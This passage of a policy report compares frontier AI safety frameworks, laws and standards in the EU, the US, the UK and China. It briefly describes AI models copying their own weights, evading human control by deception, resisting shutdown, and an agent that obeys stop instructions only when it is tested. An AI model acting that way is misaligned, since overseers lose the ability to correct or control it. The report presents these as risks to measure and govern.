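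Even the code's more detailed passages need explaining. Commitment 8 requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff and boards, and lists arrangements that count as compliance. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a legal analysis of that commitment and a further checklist. Some of the code's vagueness is deliberate, because methods change quickly and the drafters wanted companies to keep up with them. But it leaves a lot to officials' judgment, and for now they have little independent evidence to use. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

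The signatures are also weaker evidence of consensus than they look. A company that signs is choosing the easier of two ways to meet an existing legal duty, and it might not vote for the same text as a worldwide standard. Companies also could not force a vote on measures they disliked.

American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU have to comply with the Act, whether or not they sign the code. Outside the EU, the code has no legal force, and no standards body in Washington or Beijing had a vote on it. An ISO/IEC committee could borrow much of the chapter, including its definition of loss of control and its rules on elicitation, but it would then need support from countries that have no reason to carry out an EU law.

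## Developer safety frameworks and the laws that rely on them

A developer safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Developers invented these frameworks as voluntary promises. The EU code now asks each signatory to write one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have attached legal duties to them.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

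Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish them in a framework. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

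By 2025, 12 developers had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original 16 signatories. It does not list IBM or Samsung, which were original signatories.

### One framework, step by step

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, shows how it works for biological weapons:

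1. **Choose the risks.** Anthropic sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. It sets none for cyber offence or harmful manipulation.
2. **Set the threshold.** For known weapons, the threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The help must extend to making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploying it.
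3. **Evaluate.** Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its results and reasoning in a risk report every three to six months.
4. **Apply safeguards.** These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model.
5. **Decide.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve it.

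The policy uses the word "significantly" without saying how many more novices would have to succeed, so Anthropic's staff have to judge that for each model.

OpenAI sets some of the same thresholds differently. The comparison below uses the highest relevant tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, except for known weapons, which are in the middle tier.

| Risk | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's threshold |
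|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Novel weapons | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological one without human intervention |
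| Cyber offence | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on its own |
| Automated research | Doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost | No separate threshold; self-improvement comes under loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Still exploratory |

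A model that explained how to produce a known pathogen but not how to spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. OpenAI's baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices is the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, a company can't call a model harmless just because last year's model was almost as helpful.

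Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and has since announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

### The threshold for automated research

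Anthropic has found its threshold for automated research hard to define. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. This is a much stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

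In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI help keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the revised threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may simply continue at the same pace.

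Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, an outside reviewer, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

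Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, but it does require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such models. The policy requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The policy allows this, but nobody could have predicted the pause from the threshold alone.

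### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agree on

The Frontier Model Forum describes current practice in a series of technical reports, the first of which covers capability assessments. A later report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), explains why frameworks cover so few risks. The frameworks are meant for dangers that a model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause severe and large-scale harm, that have a credible path to that harm, and that could be sudden or irreversible.

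The Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including loss of control and automated research. Every member's framework covered at least two. The three do not include harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires signatories to assess.

The report also separates two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability" threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The other determines whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release or train further once the safeguards are in place. The first is easier to define because testers can measure what a model does, while the second also depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope with an attack.

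The Forum's members had not agreed on whether to judge risk against the level at a fixed date or against what other models already make possible. A fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead, but a moving baseline lets small increases in risk add up. The Forum called this an open question that would benefit from an industry-wide approach.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

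In December 2025, researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives a score and supporting quotations for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

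| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The companies could improve most quickly on governance by copying one another, since at least one of them already does well on most criteria. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would still score only 39%.

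Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has published. Scoring also involves judgement, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The results don't cover the versions that companies issued in 2026. A low score therefore shows that a document promises little that outsiders can check, but it doesn't show that the company is careless.

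### Revisions that tightened and loosened commitments

Companies can change their frameworks whenever they choose, and the larger developers have done so often.

| Revision | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Full evaluations every six months instead of three |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | New research categories, such as hiding abilities and resisting shutdown | Persuasion dropped as a risk category |
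| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No unconditional promise to pause without adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | New "tracked" capability levels and a stricter security level | |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
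| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Public disclosure of redactions in risk reports | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Companies revised some frameworks after failing to meet their requirements. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

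The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is serious, but it is in tension with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. A personal post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar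 commitments.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion also drew criticism. The company argued that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, because the old "Critical" level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet the EU code.

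The assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the April update an improvement overall, but considered its governance section thin and noted that decisions under it still depend on internal judgement.

### California, New York and the federal proposals

In January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, made it mandatory for large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. These are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must also follow the framework and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks and manages the risks of using models internally. It must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best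 practices.

The law names no standard and sets no threshold. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though according to the SaferAI study it is unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has advanced its own bill, SB 315. In OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the three states' legislation as a step towards a common baseline.

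The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a week of federal activity in June 2026, when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft Great American AI Act. OpenAI also published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes building a national framework on the state laws. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing no bill.

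*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators in companies with access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of AI self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Audits and embedded evaluators would address a weakness of SB 53, which leaves the company to judge whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

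### What the frameworks cite

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework responds briefly to the California clause on standards, saying that the company's approach is "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework. It does not identify any clause that it follows or explain how either document shaped a risk tier. It also credits METR's original proposal for scaling policies.

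OpenAI is more definite about information security. It aligns its programme with ISO 27001 and three related standards, and lists ISO 27001 certification among its outside checks. These standards contain controls that the company can follow and an auditor can verify. No formal standard offers equivalent controls for pathogen tests or capability thresholds.

Anthropic's policy cites no ISO, IEC or IEEE standard. For theft by powerful attackers, it refers to a security level devised by RAND, a US think tank. It leaves the legal definitions in SB 53 to separate compliance documents. But it suggests that standards bodies could review developers' safety arguments and enforce quality until governments do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says it is informed by the wider discussion of frontier frameworks.

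For guidance on dangerous capabilities, developers draw mainly on one another and on research groups. The California clause could have more effect if a standards body published a usable standard on these capabilities, because each large developer would have to describe its approach to incorporating it. At present, a large developer can satisfy the clause with a sentence about management systems.

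### Speed, self-set limits and legal incentives

Developer frameworks change faster than formal standards and are more specific. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and in one of those revisions it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons to reflect a better understanding of the threat. SC 42 began amending its vocabulary a year before the first of those revisions, and the European edition is not due until 2027. A committee would also have struggled to agree on a threshold for automated research, since the developer that wrote it has had to redefine it twice this year.

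The same freedom lets a company change a limit as its models approach it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material changes go to a board committee. Outsiders can read the changes and object to them but cannot vote on them.

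SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises, which may discourage them from making precise ones. For example, the two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both have models that can help novices produce a pathogen. Alder promises in its framework to get three independent evaluations before each release, while Birch writes that it "may seek outside input as appropriate". If both release a model after two evaluations, only Alder has broken its framework.

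The fine may be too small to change much anyway. Birch expects $2 billion a year from its model, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be

$1 million / $2 billion = 0.05%

of a year's revenue, or a little over four hours of sales. Bad publicity might cost it more.

OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law, and its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that shows how it meets legal requirements. Keeping the two separate lets the company experiment with new safeguards without making each one a legal duty, but regulators may have the least power over the safeguards that go furthest beyond what the law requires.

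## Guidance from safety institutes and governments

Governments also publish voluntary guidance for developers on frontier risks. Much of it comes from AI safety institutes, state bodies whose technical staff test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In China, a formal standards committee wrote much of the guidance, so China is a useful test of whether such a committee can name these risks.

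### What standing the guidance has

A safety institute usually asks for comments on its guidance, but it decides on the final text itself, without a vote by countries or companies. The US institute is part of NIST, which published draft guidelines on AI misuse in July 2024. It received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and published a new draft six months later.

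Institutes also have access to unreleased models, which most standards writers do not. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A NIST presentation (2026) lists cyber, chemical and biological abilities among the things its staff assess. The institutes can therefore try out a method before recommending it.

This guidance is voluntary, and companies that follow it receive no certification. Procurement could give the guidance more force. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluating models before agencies use them. But a government can also withdraw its guidance without anyone else's approval.

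### NIST on deliberate misuse

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 lists 12 risks, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lower barriers to cyberattacks, and large-scale disinformation. It suggests planning how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. For example, the profile recommends criteria for deactivating a system, but doesn't cover what to do if the system resists.

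The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a document numbered AI 800-1, is closer to a developer's safety framework. It has seven objectives:

1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the developer predicts the model's abilities from similar released models. It writes "threat profiles" that cover who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow.
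2. **Plan.** It matches safeguards to the predicted abilities and allows time to build them.
3. **Prevent theft.** If a model is safe only while it stays secret, the developer should not build it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.
4. **Measure.** Cheap automated tests come first. If they are inconclusive or suggest a danger, the developer runs more precise ones.
5. **Reduce the risk before release.** It should consider leaving a margin of safety, with a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain.
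6. **Monitor.** It watches for misuse, offers rewards for reporting flaws and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith.
7. **Disclose.** It regularly publishes its methods, results and safeguards, apart from details that would themselves be dangerous.

Red teamers cannot make a real weapon, so they use a substitute task, and the institute recommends one at least as easy as the real thing. If a well-equipped team fails at an easier task, attackers would probably fail at the real one. Failure at a harder substitute would be little evidence of that.

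The draft would do little to stop Birch, the invented company, from releasing its dangerous model. Under the draft, Birch should compare the remaining risk with a tolerance it set itself, as under ISO/IEC 42001. But it would face more pressure to publish how it reached its decision.

The institute also tells developers to measure how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing tools, including existing models. This baseline changes as new tools and models appear, so it has the weakness that the Frontier Model Forum pointed out.

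The draft does not cover accidental harm. Its definition of a dual-use model, which the institute copied from President Biden's executive order, includes models that can evade human control by deception. But the seven objectives address misuse by people, not models that act against their operators.

President Trump revoked that order in the month the second draft came out, and no final version seems to have followed. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since then its guidance has mostly covered how to measure models, and less which risks a developer should manage. The change of mandate probably contributed, although the institute already aimed to improve measurement.

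### Later US guidance on tests and incidents

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. NIST has also published AI 800-3, on statistics for benchmark results, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers trials that measure how much a model helps people. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI under an executive order that Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

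US guidance again covers loss of control, now as part of incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers voluntary advice on "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits or oversight. This puts it at step 4 of the coverage scale for loss of control. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that NIST may also revise its older guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, an idea from a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

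Some US guidance is not public, whereas anyone can buy an ISO standard. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

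### British guidance on safeguards and self-replication

Britain's AI Security Institute has concentrated on methods. Its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, from February 2025, asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all this is enough. The method applies equally well to misuse involving pathogens and cyberattacks, but the developer decides how much protection is sufficient.

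The institute has also published tests relevant to loss of control. RepliBench, from April 2025, breaks self-replication down into smaller abilities, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Current models are much stronger. RepliBench measures whether a model could copy itself, not whether it would try. No formal standard includes such a test.

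### The international network's tests

The British and American institutes belong to a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members have run three joint testing exercises. The first two, in November 2024 and February 2025, mainly tested how models perform in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The members wanted to compare testing methods more than to rank models.

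In July 2026 the network turned some of this experience into guidance for independent evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One of its main recommendations is to keep the tasks used for adjusting a test separate from those used for the final result. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about

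50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

An evaluator who reports that score would overstate the model's ability by 9 points. The network suggests reserving 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. With 25 reserved tasks, the average score would return to 50%, but its standard error would double to 10 points. The network therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

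The network also advises evaluators to report any sign that a model recognises it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Identifying such cases remains an open research problem, so the guidance would not have exposed the agent that obeys stop instructions only in tests.

The network's guidance does not cover several of the tests most relevant to frontier risk: red teaming, agent evaluations, human uplift trials, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it can produce a sound score but will not learn which scores indicate danger.

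The guidance builds heavily on NIST's AI 800-2, so the network's ten members are partly agreeing with a draft by one of them. NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus from a network meeting in San Diego in December 2025 reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. Under its first action, developers should pay attention to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This action touches on all five categories of frontier risk but gives little detail on how to test for them.

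In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Organisations voluntarily answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The first 20 reports, published in April 2025, included those from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but a company can answer a question about thresholds by describing its own, however lenient.

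### Chinese guidance and standards

The main Chinese text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, came out in September 2025. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it with others under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, help with cyberattacks, and escape human control. It includes preventing loss of control among its principles and recommends that people keep the final say.

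TC260 had named some of these dangers earlier, in TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The document tells providers to watch for AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The same document sets precise tests for banned content. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The document has no equivalent test or pass mark for self-replication or weapons. In 2025 China turned many of the requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which focuses on training data, model security and content.

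A formal standards committee can therefore name catastrophic misuse and loss of control. China's standards body did so again when it proposed TS 25568 to SC 42. But the clearest wording appears to be in a framework and a technical document, neither of which is a national standard. Agreement is also easier to reach within one country, under a single regulator, than among dozens of national bodies.

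The most detailed Chinese text is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published outside the standards system in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, manipulation, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. No tested model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation. Ziosi and colleagues class the framework as an independent proposal, separate from regional efforts such as China's official framework and the EU code.

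On the five-step coverage scale, the main texts score as follows:

| Text | CBRN misuse | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| AI 800-1, second draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G7 code of conduct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| China's Framework 2.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
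| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Most formal standards score 1 or 2 for the same risks. No text in the table reaches step 5, because none contains an auditable requirement on these risks.

### Fort's three routes into international standards

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that institutes should help write standards because they have technical skill, foreign contacts and the standing of a government body. Fort judged three possible routes by how quickly they could respond to new developments, how legitimate other countries would find them, and how much expertise they would bring.

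| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and interoperability |

The routes can be combined. For example, a small group could quickly agree on a text and then submit it to SC 42. Fort also warned that most institutes had neither the mandate nor the staff to write standards, and that US suspicion of China's role in standards bodies could block the second route. In SC 42, an institute can only advise its national body or nominate experts.

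The first route has produced guidance on testing but not the shared safety thresholds that Fort hoped for, because the network does not address how to interpret test results. On the second route, China set up a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but China and the United States do not seem to have produced a joint standard since.

The third route has gone furthest. Singapore, a member of the network, proposed the SC 42 standard on testing generative AI that is now a working draft. NIST is trying to contribute more directly through "zero drafts", a pilot project it announced in 2025. NIST picks a subject, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, and writes a preliminary text. It then submits the text to a standards body, which can change or reject it. This lets people who could not afford to join a committee take part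 in the early drafting.

The first subjects were documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI. They match NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards. Fort reports that the plan listed shared testing practices as urgent and ready for standardisation. Neither subject is specific to dangerous capabilities, although a general testing standard could support tests for them.

Institutes have had less to contribute to JTC 21, which has no project on general-purpose models. Fort considers the EU AI Office similar to an institute, but the office is part of the Commission, which only observes the committee's meetings.

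A good zero draft gives a committee a text to start from, but it saves only part of the time needed to produce a standard, because the usual ISO and IEC comment and voting periods still follow. NIST also cannot stop other countries from removing a passage they dislike.

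## Whether disagreement explains the gap in formal standards

Formal standards hardly mention frontier risks, while the EU code, developers' frameworks and government guidance cover them at length. One explanation is that formal bodies could not agree on what to write, so the content went into documents that don't require consensus.

The claim that disagreement explains the gap has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, someone raised dangerous capabilities or loss of control in a standards committee, its members failed to agree, and the material moved elsewhere. In the weak form, nobody tried because everyone expected the attempt to fail. The strong form is easier to test because a failed attempt should leave evidence.

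### Traces of a failed attempt

The strong form would gain support if national bodies voted down a proposal for a new project, a draft failed its ballot, or a working group deleted a passage because its members could not agree on it. The reason for a rejection would matter too, because committees also reject proposals that are vague or duplicate other work.

IEEE dropped a draft chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from *Ethically Aligned Design* before publication, which comes closest to a case of deleted text. But IEEE dropped other draft chapters too, and the omission alone does not show whether the writers disagreed, ran out of time or wanted a shorter book.

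One clear attempt to bring frontier risks into SC 42 has succeeded so far. The committee took on TS 25568, the Chinese proposal whose outline named catastrophic threats. If members removed those passages before publication because they could not agree on them, that would be good evidence for the strong form of the disagreement explanation.

Other attempts may have failed without outsiders hearing of them. Roberts and Ziosi note that there is very little public data on how standards are made. Many institutions do not disclose who proposed a standard or who helped draft it. A proposal can also fail in a national body before it reaches an international committee. The strong form is therefore neither proven nor refuted.

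### Whether the content ever entered a formal body

Content can only leave a formal body if it was there first, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | IEEE publishes a draft chapter on AGI safety |
| April 2018 | SC 42 holds its first meeting |
| March 2019 | IEEE publishes the finished book without the chapter |
| April 2019 | A researcher at Oxford urges the use of international standards for AI research and development |
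| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first developer safety framework |
| 2024 | China proposes TS 25568 to SC 42 |
| July 2025 | The EU code of practice appears |

Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that existing standards bodies could achieve consensus among experts and spread the results around the world. The idea of using formal bodies is therefore more than four years older than the first developer framework. But a standards project can start only with a proposal to a committee, and Cihon's paper was a think-tank report.

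The developers' frameworks appear to have started outside the standards committees, rather than leaving them because of disagreement. OpenAI credits METR's proposal for scaling policies, not a draft standard, and Anthropic's first policy appeared before China made its proposal to SC 42. The EU code exists because the AI Act called for one. Legislators may have expected the committees to be slow or divided, which would fit the weak form of the disagreement explanation, but the code did not depend on a committee failing first.

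### SC 42's plan for 2025

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 circulated a plan in September 2025 that gives the best picture of its priorities. The committee had 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, including 17 projects added in the previous year. The new areas included healthcare terms, human-machine teaming, standards for financial services, incident reporting and the risks of generative AI. None of the new areas was specific to frontier AI.

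The plan also gives examples of the working groups' road maps:

| Working group | Within 12 months | Within 36 months | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Map the standards on management, risk and terminology | Consider revising existing texts | Consider revising existing texts |
| Data | Data management for AI agents | Origin and history of data | Data that quantum computers store or process |
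| Use cases and applications | Human-machine teaming | Teaming with AI agents | New topics drawn from use cases |
| Computational approaches | Performance, training efficiency and smaller models | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | "potential AGI related topic" |

If work on the AGI topic began in September 2030 and took three years, the standard would appear in 2033. It might not deal with control, because the group responsible studies computational methods. The examples don't include the group on trustworthiness, which is a more natural fit for frontier risks, so its intentions are unknown.

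A committee that could start 17 projects in a year had some room for frontier AI but used it for other subjects. That is evidence that frontier AI was a low priority, but it does little to show whether members disagreed about it, because the road map would look the same whether members had rejected the subject or nobody had suggested it. The distant date for AGI could be a compromise between members who wanted to start now and members who never wanted to start, or it could be a guess.

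The challenges SC 42 lists are mostly organisational, such as managing a growing programme and too many calls. They don't include disagreement over frontier AI, though a committee has little reason to report its disagreements to its parent body.

### Unsettled science and the perplexity dispute

Another possible explanation is that the science is not ready. ISO and IEC allow only verifiable requirements, so a standard that limited a model's capability would need an agreed way to measure it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which measure to use.

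*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has n tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, then

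loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards.

The number depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with log probabilities that sum to −12 for both, but one splits the sentence into four tokens and the other into six.

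| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens | 12 / 4 = 3 | e³ ≈ 20 |
| Six tokens | 12 / 6 = 2 | e² ≈ 7.4 |

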